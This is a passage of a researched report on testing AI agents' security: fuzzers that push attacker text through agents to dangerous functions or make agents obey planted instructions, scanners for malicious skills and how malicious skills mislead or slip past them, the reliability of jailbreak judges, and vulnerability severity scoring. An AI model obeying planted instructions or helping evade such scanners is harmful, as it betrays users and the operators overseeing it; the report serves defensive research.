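Testing a server directly can't show whether a model would ever make the dangerous call. This limitation matters if only an agent can use the server, but not if strangers can reach it over the internet.

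### Reaching dangerous code through the model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, describe AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that looks for requests that carry an attacker's text through the model into a dangerous function. It works roughly like this:

1. It searches the agent's source code for functions that could do damage, such as ones that run text as code, and traces which tools call them.
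2. A language model reads the names of those tools and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request and records which code runs.
4. If the agent picked the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If a check in the code blocked the way, a solver works out a value that would pass, and AgentFuzz puts it into the request.
5. Once a request reaches the function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless payload, such as a command to print the number 1, and checks whether it arrives.

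AgentFuzz chooses which request to mutate next with this score:

score = 0.5S + 0.5/x − 0.2f − 0.1c

Here S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the code that ran matches the target. The distance x is the number of steps left to the dangerous function, f is how many times the fuzzer has chosen this request, and c is how many times it has chosen the same route through the code. With S = 8, x = 2, f = 3 and c = 5, the score is 4 + 0.25 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 3.15. Moving from two steps away to one adds only 0.25, so the model's rating usually matters far more than the distance.

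AgentFuzz tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 flaws in 14 of them. When it chose requests at random, it still found 26. LLMSmith, an older tool that finds suspicious routes by analysing the source code, found 10 flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz raised none because it reports a flaw only after its payload has reached the function.

Liu and colleagues put the share of flaws found at 97%, but they count only flaws that one of the two tools found. They also checked 83 of the places that AgentFuzz marked as safe, about a tenth of the total, and found one more flaw. That suggests AgentFuzz missed roughly ten flaws, though a single case is very weak evidence.

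A successful test with a harmless payload doesn't prove that a real attack would work, because the model may refuse to pass on something plainly malicious. Liu and colleagues tried real payloads and all 34 worked, but 14 needed extra text to overcome the model's resistance. Some developers had told the model to reject risky requests instead of checking the tool arguments in code.

Newer fuzzers apply similar methods to other targets. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searches for dangerous functions in MCP servers, then evolves prompts that make an agent call the right tool with the right arguments. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, which looks for requests that make an agent use up its resources.

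| Fuzzer | Tested on | Confirmed flaws | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents | 34 | 23 |
| AgentDoS | 20 agents | 36 | 15 |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 MCP server repositories | 106 | 67 |

VIPER-MCP found only about one flaw per 376 repositories, but it may have missed others because it covers only three kinds of flaw and leaves out tools that are meant to run any command they receive. Flaws that take several steps are also easy to miss. For example, AgentFuzz missed one in which an agent stores the attacker's text after one message and passes it to a dangerous function only after a later message. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) targets flaws that involve several tools in a row.

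### Making an agent obey text it reads

Other fuzzers test the weakness in the marker-file example, where every tool works as designed but the agent follows instructions from the wrong person. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the prompt-fuzzing loop to text that an agent finds in its surroundings, such as an email or a product page. The oracle checks the surroundings afterwards, for example by looking in an inbox for a message the agent should not have sent. A prompt scores higher if it succeeds on tasks where earlier prompts failed.

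AgentVigil succeeded in 71% of cases against an agent based on o3-mini and, on a different benchmark, in 70% of cases against one based on GPT-4o. Both rates were nearly double those of the benchmarks' own attacks. Its prompts also worked 67% of the time on a Gemini model not used during the search. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) guides the search with the sequence of tool calls instead of code coverage. If a planted text makes the agent read a file and then open a web page for the first time, the fuzzer keeps that text and mutates it, even if the attack failed.

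VeriGrey's mutations also try to make the planted task look like a necessary part of the user's own task. The researchers ran up to 100 tests for each of 97 user tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, and counted a planted task as successful if the agent completed it at least once:

| Version | All planted tasks | Hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGrey | 70.7% | 43.3% |
| Without tool-call feedback | 59.6% | 21.6% |
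| Without the link to the user's task | 44.0% | 13.4% |
| Blackbox fuzzer | 37.7% | 11.3% |

The wording of the planted text mattered more than the feedback, but the feedback doubled the success rate on hard tasks, which usually take more steps. AgentVigil's code wasn't available, so Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with their own blackbox fuzzer inspired by it. Their fuzzer keeps every new prompt, promising or not, so the comparison doesn't show that VeriGrey beats AgentVigil itself.

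### Scanning tool descriptions and skills

A scanner can also check a tool for signs of malice before anyone connects it. For example, the tool's description might tell the model to do something unrelated to the tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified only six suspicious descriptions in a public registry, and four of them were demonstrations.

Skills have been a bigger problem. A skill is a folder of instructions for an agent, often with scripts, and people share them on public hubs. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) reports that attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to one hub, ClawHub, in early 2026, and that these reached 247,000 installations.

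AI-Infra-Guard checks MCP servers and skills for 14 categories of risk, according to Help Net Security. Yang and colleagues say it looks for problems including stolen credentials, hidden instructions, poisoned tool descriptions and tools with confusingly similar names. The scanner checks a skill without running it. It first searches the files for clues, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. A language model then reads the relevant files and compares what the skill does with its stated purpose. Reading a file of passwords may be normal for a skill that manages settings but is suspicious in one that reports the weather.

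Its accuracy depends heavily on the judge model. Help Net Security gives false positive rates from 1.20% to 18.67% on SkillTrustBench, Zhuque Lab's set of 5,520 labelled samples. But Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* explains that the published scores come from a fixed subset of 556, of which only 166 are harmless. The percentages in the technical report work out as follows:

| Judge model | Risky skills missed (of 390) | Harmless skills flagged (of 166) |
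|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 15 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 2 |
| GPT 5.5 | 4 | 31 |

The lowest rate is based on only two false alarms, and the true figure could easily be 4%. The highest rate means that the scanner flags nearly one harmless skill in five. Help Net Security misreads it as the share of flags that are a waste of time. If 10 of 1,000 skills were malicious, the scanner would raise about 185 false alarms and at most 10 real ones.

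Zhuque Lab made both AI-Infra-Guard and the benchmark, and it created some of the benchmark's malicious skills by adding attacks to real ones. In an independent test, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from several collections. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as its model, AI-Infra-Guard missed 20.2% of the malicious skills and flagged 7.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 3.8% and 3.0% on the leaderboard. The rules differed, since the leaderboard counts merely suspicious skills as risky and the independent test left them out. The independent test was probably also harder, because it included harmless skills that earlier researchers had mistaken for malicious.

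Across three judge models, AI-Infra-Guard missed malicious skills 412 times. In 324 of those cases, it had detected the bad behaviour but dismissed it during its own review, often because it classed the problem as out of scope or treated instructions without code as harmless. One of the tested scanners made the opposite mistake and blocked a phone-call skill for sending a key to the service that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in.

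Repeating a scan can change the verdict. With Qwen3.6 as its model, AI-Infra-Guard gave differing verdicts across three runs for 64.3% of the skills in one collection from public hubs, and for 11.2% in the collection where its verdicts were most consistent.

Fixed rules give the same answer every time but can miss most malicious skills. ClawHub's own rules flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, partly because an attack can consist of plain English instructions that match no rule. The best performer was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that an ordinary coding agent follows to check skills. With Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

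Scanners also differ in what they look for. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that about 17% to 42% of skills failed a scan, depending on the scanner. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found potentially dangerous patterns in 26.1% of skills but signs of malicious intent in only 5.2%, and attributes most of the rest to careless development. A scanner that reports every careless script will flag far more skills than one that reports only attacks.

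### Misleading the scanner

A scanner that uses a language model has the same weakness as the agents it protects, because it reads files that an attacker may have written. A malicious skill can contain instructions for the scanner to ignore a problem or end the scan early.

To strengthen its defences, AI-Infra-Guard 4.1.9 puts anything it reads from a file or tool into a separate, marked block and tells the model to treat that block as data, never as commands. Yang and colleagues also describe limits in the surrounding code that prevent text from a tool from adding tasks or ending the scan, and that keep the scanner from reading files outside the folder it is checking.

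The team told Help Net Security that the marked block significantly reduces simple and moderately sophisticated attacks, but called it "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". This caution is justified because labelling text as data doesn't force the model to treat it that way. In earlier tests of forged control markers, models often followed planted instructions even after the tokeniser had turned the markers into ordinary text.

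Marking text as data also does little to stop an attacker who doesn't give the scanner instructions. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past every scanner it tried, including ClawHub's and Cisco's. Some of the skills hid the harmful part where a scanner didn't check, such as in an unsupported file type. Another left a harmful setting in plain view and explained it as normal company practice. Cisco's scanner flagged the setting as low risk and rated the skill safe. Trail of Bits found the right wording through a few hours of trial and error, which was possible because anyone can run the scanner as often as they like.

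A scanner that ignores such explanations will flag legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents load code in a way that looks extremely suspicious, probably to work around a restriction in the environment where they run. But attackers can get malicious skills past a scanner that accepts these explanations, so Trail of Bits advises organisations to install skills only from collections that people they trust have reviewed.

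## How far can a scanner's result be trusted?

A prompt scanner's attack success rate is only as accurate as its detectors, and researchers who checked detectors against human labels have found many mistakes. Testers can partly correct for these mistakes by labeling some of the replies themselves. Correcting for the choice of prompts is harder, so a scan is better at showing that a system has got worse than at showing that it's safe.

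### The first measurement

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues ran four scanners on the same four models: Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The scanners were garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, Meta's test suite for models that write code. The scanners sent about 5,000 attack prompts, and the researchers labelled over 1,000 of the replies by hand.

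The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, for garak. Brokman and colleagues convert this to a margin of error of 26 percentage points in a category where garak had reported a 23% success rate, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to 49%.

Most of the reported string-matching mistakes are easy to understand. One detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had just said it was willing to write unethical content. Another searched for a character's name followed by a colon, so it missed a reply that left out the colon.

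PyRIT and Giskard, which rely more on judge models, made fewer mistakes overall. A judge reads the whole reply and is usually given the attack's goal, so it can distinguish a model that mentions ethics from one that refuses on ethical grounds. But judges also misapplied their instructions. One identified half of a reply as harmful but still passed it because the other half was a refusal. Another marked a plain refusal as a failure because it didn't offer the user a way to report problems, a requirement that a language model had generated for the test.

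The judges' advantage may be smaller than the published figures suggest. PyRIT's multi-turn test had only 20 prompts, so a single mistake would give a 5% margin of error, yet the figure listed for one model is 0.1%. Several other figures are just as small, and they look like fractions printed as percentages. If so, PyRIT's judge did about as badly on multi-turn attacks as garak's detectors did on jailbreaks.

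### Measurements since 2024

Some of the same researchers later tested garak again. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 replies from three models in 25 attack categories. They gave these replies to both garak's default detectors, most of which use fixed rules, and a judge model, Grok 4.1. The detectors and the judge model disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those.

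GPT-5.2 then decided who was right. By its verdicts, the default detectors were right 72% of the time in the 22 disputed categories, and the judge 89%. The averages hide large differences:

| Attack category | Default detectors right | Judge model right |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
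| Replaying training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Antivirus test strings | 100.0% | 97.8% |

An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, and reversing every verdict would raise it to 98%. The detector and GPT-5.2 probably applied nearly opposite criteria for a successful attack. Fixed rules did better in four categories, including the antivirus strings, where the detector only has to find an exact sequence of characters.

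Using the judge everywhere added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Using it to replace only the few worst detectors added 15 cents and raised overall accuracy to 81.9%.

These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2, which agreed with the paper's first author on 93% of 200 replies, but two language models may well make the same mistakes. The study also can't show whether garak has improved since 2024, because the study's 72% is an average and the earlier 37% was a worst case.

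garak's developers now measure their own detectors, which is a clear improvement. garak's documentation ranks them by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real failures that the detector finds. The top grade, "excellent", starts just above 0.8. A detector with one false flag in every five and one missed failure in every five would be right at that boundary. Some detectors have no score yet, and some of the labels behind the scores come from language models.

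A judge model isn't automatically better than fixed rules. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. One was a classifier that the makers of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, had trained for this job. The others were small general models with a short instruction. People considered 270 of the replies harmful, or 45%. Gao's figures work out as follows:

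| Judge | Harmful replies found (of 270) | Harmless replies flagged (of 326) | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

The same replies could make a model look very unsafe or almost safe. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general models, so better wording might have improved their results.

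Newer judges can do much better. In *RedDarwin* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with one human annotator on 95 of 100 replies and with another on 96. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three judges on 300 conversations and estimated that the best one flagged about 12% of harmless conversations and missed about 15% of harmful ones.

Judges do far worse on replies that are hard to classify. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies to harmful requests, some sent as written and some altered by attacks. On a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on one set of replies, compared with 90% in Gao's test.

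The main reason for the difference is probably how they chose the replies. They labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, and people considered 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. The result means that a second judge may not help much in sorting real hits from false ones, but it doesn't mean that half the verdicts in an ordinary scan are wrong.

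Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), several recent judge models largely agreed with one another but put the success rate of an attack on GPT-5 about 25 percentage points higher than people did. The gap amounts to only five replies out of 20, so its size is very uncertain.

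### Correcting a reported rate

If testers know how often a detector makes mistakes, they can estimate the true success rate. Let *a* be the true rate, *t* the share of successful attacks that the detector flags, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain, the reported rate *r* is then on average

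r = ta + f(1 − a)

Solving for *a* gives

a = (r − f)/(t − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

Suppose a scan reports a success rate of 12%, using a detector that catches 80% of successful attacks (*t*) and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones (*f*). The estimated true success rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 93 attacks succeeded, and the detector caught about 75 of them. It also flagged about 45 of the 907 failed attacks, for a total of 120 hits. More than a third of the hits are false alarms, even though *f* is only 5%.

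The correction can also show that a scan found nothing. With the error rates from *ATTCK-R*, t is about 85% and f about 12%, so a reported rate of 12% gives an estimate of zero, and a reported rate of 10% gives a negative one. The model may still have failed a few times, but the scan can't distinguish those failures from the judge's mistakes.

Testers estimate *t* and *f* from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the estimates in the first example came from 100 successful and 100 failed attacks. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 15%. Most of that width comes from *f*, because a small error in *f* affects the large number of failed attacks. Labelling more failed attacks would narrow the interval much more than sending more prompts.

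garak now prints a 95% interval next to its success rates when it has at least 30 results. The interval allows for detector mistakes if garak has measured them, but otherwise assumes that the detector is perfect. A narrow interval may therefore only mean that garak counted the detector's verdicts precisely.

The formula divides by *t* − *f*, so it fails when the two are close. It can also mislead when a detector makes different mistakes on different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions, and *t* − *f* was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one case where the judge's error rates differed between models, using one model's rates to correct both made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

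A judge can be equally accurate on two systems that fail equally often and still report different failure rates for them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore label some replies from each.

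### What a clean scan rules out

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that a scan finds no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean scan is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, so after 300 clean trials the rate could still be 1%.

An attack success rate of 1% is a serious problem if attackers can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An attacker with a script could make 100 attempts in a few minutes, unless the gateway limits requests.

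The bound of 3/n also holds only if the detector catches every failure. If the detector catches 80% of failures, the bound after 300 trials rises from 1% to 1.25%. Qwen2.5-3B found only 16 of Gao's 270 harmful replies, so with that model as the judge, the bound rises to about 17%.

Repeated replies to the same prompt aren't independent trials either. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) describes them as a cluster of correlated results. A scanner that sends 60 prompts five times each gets 300 replies, but a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again. In the extreme case, all five replies to a prompt always have the same outcome, so the scan has only 60 independent trials and the bound is 5%.

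Comparing two attacks' success rates is unfair when one attack gets more tries than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

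They also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, sampling 50 replies to each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best attack. Some of these successes may be errors, since one misjudged reply out of 50 is enough to count a request as a success. In Schwinn and colleagues' tests, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate in one comparison before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged replies to a request before counting it as a success.

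### Prompts that nobody drew at random

Both calculations treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population. A pollster can generalise from 1,000 voters because they were chosen at random, but a scanner's prompts are those that researchers published and someone chose to include.

A scanner's prompts don't represent ordinary use, because customers rarely send jailbreaks. If a shop's chatbot fails 9% of a scan, the share of its customers who will see a harmful reply is probably far lower.

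A scanner's prompts aren't a random sample of attacks. An attacker looks for a prompt that works and then reuses it, so the average success rate across the scanner's list may matter very little. If the list lacks the one technique that works, 300 trials without a successful attack put no upper limit on that technique's success rate.

NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy", which has wider confidence intervals because it also accounts for how the questions were selected. These wider intervals are useful if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, but they can't account for a type of attack that is missing from the test set.

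Some test prompts don't test what their labels suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found questions such as how to use an adult dating app successfully. They considered an answer a clear violation of OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A model that helpfully answers the other nine will get a worse score for no good reason.

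### Settings, updates and training

A result applies only to the settings the tester used. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies from older Llama models to each of 100 harmful requests. The success rate for a single reply stayed around 20% at most temperatures, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests slightly less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never succeeded. A scan at temperature 0 could therefore miss failures that users of the live system would eventually see.

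The system can also change after the scan. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice. If a tester uses a hosted judge model, an update to the judge can also change the attack success rate, even when the target stays the same.

A clean scan is even less informative if developers have trained the model against public probes, because the failure rate on new attacks could be well above 3/n. Testers can get some idea of the difference by also testing the model on private prompts that use the same techniques.

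### Scanning as a regression test

Many of these objections matter less if the tester only wants to know whether a change has made the system worse. The shop can run the same scan before and after it edits the chatbot's instructions. The prompts don't have to represent all attacks, because the shop is only checking whether the system still handles these. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies will do so in both runs, so the errors should roughly cancel out.

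Scanner runs can be compared only if everything apart from the system being tested stays the same, including the prompts, sampling settings and detector versions. Testers should also compare raw pass rates, because garak's relative scores depend on a set of recent models. According to its documentation, frequent updates to this set make runs hard to compare.

The scan also has to be large enough. If an attack succeeds in 10 of 500 replies before a change and 20 of 500 after it, the observed rate has doubled. But a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if the change had no effect, and more often if many of the replies came from the same few prompts.

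Detector errors don't always cancel out between versions, because an update can change the way a model writes. If the new version refuses in different words, a keyword detector may wrongly count many refusals as successful attacks. The simplest protection is to read the replies whose verdicts changed, which are usually few enough to check by hand. Rerunning the prompts behind them several times also helps, much as GRIEF replays a suspicious trace before reporting a bug.

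A new failure is usually more informative than a new pass. If the model used to refuse a prompt but now gives a harmful reply, and a person confirms it, something has gone wrong, however accurate the scanner is overall. If an attack prompt that used to work no longer does, the model may only have learned to recognise that prompt, so the developers should try new versions of the attack before closing the report.

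## How are findings ranked by severity?

Security teams rank most software flaws with CVSS, the formula behind scores such as Bleeding Llama's 9.1. It works acceptably for the software around a model, although a debatable answer to just one of its questions can move a flaw from medium to high. It is of little use for rating a model's bad replies. Organisations have drafted other scales for those, but the scales measure different things.

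### Two scores worked out by hand

A CVSS score comes from a vector, a list of short answers about the flaw. Version 3.1 has eight questions, and the answers to seven have fixed weights. The table gives the answers to those seven for two vLLM flaws in structured output, using vectors from two vulnerability databases, Exploit Intel and OSV. The first flaw lets an invalid search pattern crash the server, and the second lets a valid but slow pattern tie it up.

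| Question | Invalid pattern (CVE-2025-48943) | Slow pattern (CVE-2026-73556) |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| How complex is it? | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | An ordinary one, 0.62 | No, 0.85 |
| Does another person have to do something? | No, 0.85 | No, 0.85 |
| Harm to confidentiality (C) | None, 0 | None, 0 |
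| Harm to integrity (I) | None, 0 | None, 0 |
| Harm to availability (A) | High, 0.56 | Low, 0.22 |

The eighth question is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable software. Here it doesn't, so the simpler version of NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* applies:

exploitability = 8.22 × the first four weights multiplied together

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place. For the invalid pattern, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835 and impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The total is 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5. For the slow pattern, exploitability is 3.887 and impact is 1.412. The total is 5.299, which rounds up to 5.3. Both scores are in the medium band, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9.

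The second score depends on the availability rating. "Low" means the service gets slower or less reliable, and "high" means the attacker can shut it down. According to OSV, one request can occupy a processor core and stall the structured output part of the engine, which arguably fits either rating. A "high" rating would raise the score to 3.887 + 3.595, or 7.5 after rounding, and move the flaw into the high band. Red Hat's *Bug 2497509 (CVE-2026-55574)* (2026) rates the very similar earlier flaw as high.

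The answer on whether the sender needs an account is also unreliable. Both patterns reach the server through the same feature, so the answer depends more on how the operator has set up the server than on the flaw. If the first scorer had also assumed that the server required no account, the crash would have scored 7.5 too.

### Version 4.0

Many flaws now have scores from two versions of CVSS, and their severity ratings can differ. Tokarev and Itach give the two use-after-free flaws that Cyera found in llama.cpp's server a score of 8.1 ("high") in version 3.1 and 9.2 ("critical") in version 4.0.

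The newer version drops the question about whether damage spreads. Scorers instead rate harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* shows. They also separately rate two sources of difficulty, the defences an attacker has to defeat and the conditions that have to hold, such as two threads colliding at the right moment. The score now comes from a table of combinations ranked by experts, with small adjustments, rather than from a simple formula.

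How hard a flaw is to exploit matters much less in this table, which probably explains the gap in Cyera's scores. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives a stranger on the network full control scores 9.8 if it's easy to exploit and 8.1 if it's hard. Under version 4.0, the same difference lowers the score only from 9.3 to 9.2.

Neither score reflects that these flaws affect only servers set to unload an idle model. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, the industry group that maintains CVSS, states that a 4.0 base score reflects the worst case for attackers and surroundings until the user enters better information. An operator who has never turned on that option can leave both flaws for later, even if they are rated critical.

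### Why severity isn't priority

FIRST intends the base score to cover only the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. That leaves out most of what a team needs to decide what to fix first, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what they could gain from it.

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets applications use models from many providers through one interface. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes a flaw in its feature for testing MCP servers before saving them. The gateway checked that the caller had a valid key, but not that they were an administrator, before running a start-up command included in the request. Any employee with an ordinary key could therefore run commands on the gateway's machine.

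The developers disclosed the flaw in April 2026. In June, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it. The flaw had become much more urgent, but there was no reason to change its base score because the flaw itself was the same.

The security company Horizon3.ai also found that attackers could do without the key by using a second flaw, in the web framework that LiteLLM is built on. If the attacker ends up with full control, the 3.1 formula gives 8.8 with an ordinary account and 9.8 without one. A team that looks at each CVE separately could easily miss the combination. (It's unclear whether the real attackers used the second flaw.)

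A gateway is also worth more to an attacker than most servers. Infosecurity Magazine explained in October 2026, when it reported two more LiteLLM flaws, that a gateway holds a company's keys for every model provider it uses. An attacker who takes it over can run up bills with each provider and may be able to reach other connected systems. The October flaws affected versions before 1.83.9, so a company that had installed 1.83.7 to fix the June flaw had to update again.

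### Predicting and deciding

CISA's list is useful, but it includes a flaw only after somebody has been attacked. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days, using over 1,400 features, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Its estimate for the vLLM crash was 0.24%, which is the same whether a hobbyist or a hospital runs the server. Neither EPSS nor CISA's list covers findings without a CVE, which include most problems with a model's behaviour.

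SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) replaces the score with a decision tree, in which a few answers lead directly to an action. CISA (2026) issued a directive on 10 June that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer others. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the four questions behind it:

1. Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
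2. Can the public reach the affected system?
3. Can attackers automate the attack?
4. Would the attack give them total control or only partial control?

Together, the answers determine which of four deadlines applies. The organisation can change only the second answer, since the other three are facts about the flaw. The security company Tenable estimates that taking a system off the public internet can move 76.7% of CVEs from the shorter deadlines to the group that agencies may defer. Tenable sells software for finding exposed systems, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but the advice is sound. A flaw in a model server that only the company's own gateway can reach is far less urgent than the same flaw in a server with a public address.

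Applying the tree still requires judgement. CISA answered that nobody is known to have exploited the vLLM crash, that attackers can't automate it and that its impact is partial. The answer on automation is a little surprising because one bad request causes the crash, though the need for an account may explain it.

### One disputed flaw, several ratings

GRIEF's most alarming finding was a vLLM flaw in which one customer's request seemed to change another's answer. GCVE lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 5.6 for it and two CVSS 4.0 scores, 6.3 from the CVE record and 2.9 from NIST's database. Red Hat rates the flaw "moderate". The EPSS estimate of the chance of exploitation was 0.29% in late August 2026.

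The two 4.0 scores come from the same answers, one of which is that the attack has been demonstrated publicly but there are no known real attacks. The 2.9 seems to include this factor, while the 6.3 is a base score, calculated for the worst case. CVEFeed, a site that logs changes to CVEs, dates the switch from 6.3 to 2.9 to 29 April. INCIBE's copy from 1 May has the lower score and doesn't mention a dispute, so the dispute probably didn't cause the change.

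CVSS scores are a poor guide here because the main uncertainty is whether a flaw exists. CVSS 3.1 has an optional metric for confidence in a report, but even its lowest value reduces the score by only 8%, and CVSS 4.0 dropped the metric. If the wrong answers come from harmless rounding, the score should be zero. If customers can read each other's cached text, the confidentiality impact should be "high" rather than "low", which raises the 3.1 score from 5.6 to 7.0.

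Doubtful severity claims will probably become more common. ISRG, the non-profit that runs the Let's Encrypt certificate service, writes in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that AI-written bug reports are now usually worth reading but still often wrong about severity or exploitability.

### Scoring a bad reply

CVSS measures harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. If somebody gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous poison, the chatbot hasn't leaked private data, changed any records or stopped running, so all three impact weights are 0. Under NIST's equations, a flaw with no impact scores 0.0, however easy the attack is.

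CVSS still works for some attacks on models. If a planted instruction makes an agent email a customer's address to a stranger, CVSS can score that like any other loss of confidentiality. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, recommends CVSS for many AI security findings and customer-specific scoring for AI safety.

Prompt scanners mostly rank findings by attack success rate, as garak's reports do. This is easy to automate, but it measures only how often an attack works, not how much harm it does. *SceneJailEval* similarly criticises most jailbreak tests for labelling each reply "yes" or "no" without measuring how harmful it is.

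For example, suppose a shop's chatbot repeats a harmless test string in 80% of attempts and refunds the wrong person's order in 1%. The report ranks the string first. If each repeated string costs the shop a cent and each wrong refund costs $100, then 1,000 attempts of each kind would cost $8 for the strings and $1,000 for the refunds. An attacker would also ignore the string and keep asking for refunds, rather than try both equally.

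### Four scales for AI findings

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security mistakes, has tried to extend CVSS to agents. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, AIVSS, reached version 0.8 in March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced. The formula is

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × T] × M

Here B is the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score. F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for traits that make an agent more dangerous, such as acting without approval, powerful tools and long-term memory. T is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. M is 1 with weak protections and falls to 0.67 with strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. With B = 8.7, F = 8, T = 0.97 and M = 1, the score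 is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 9.7.

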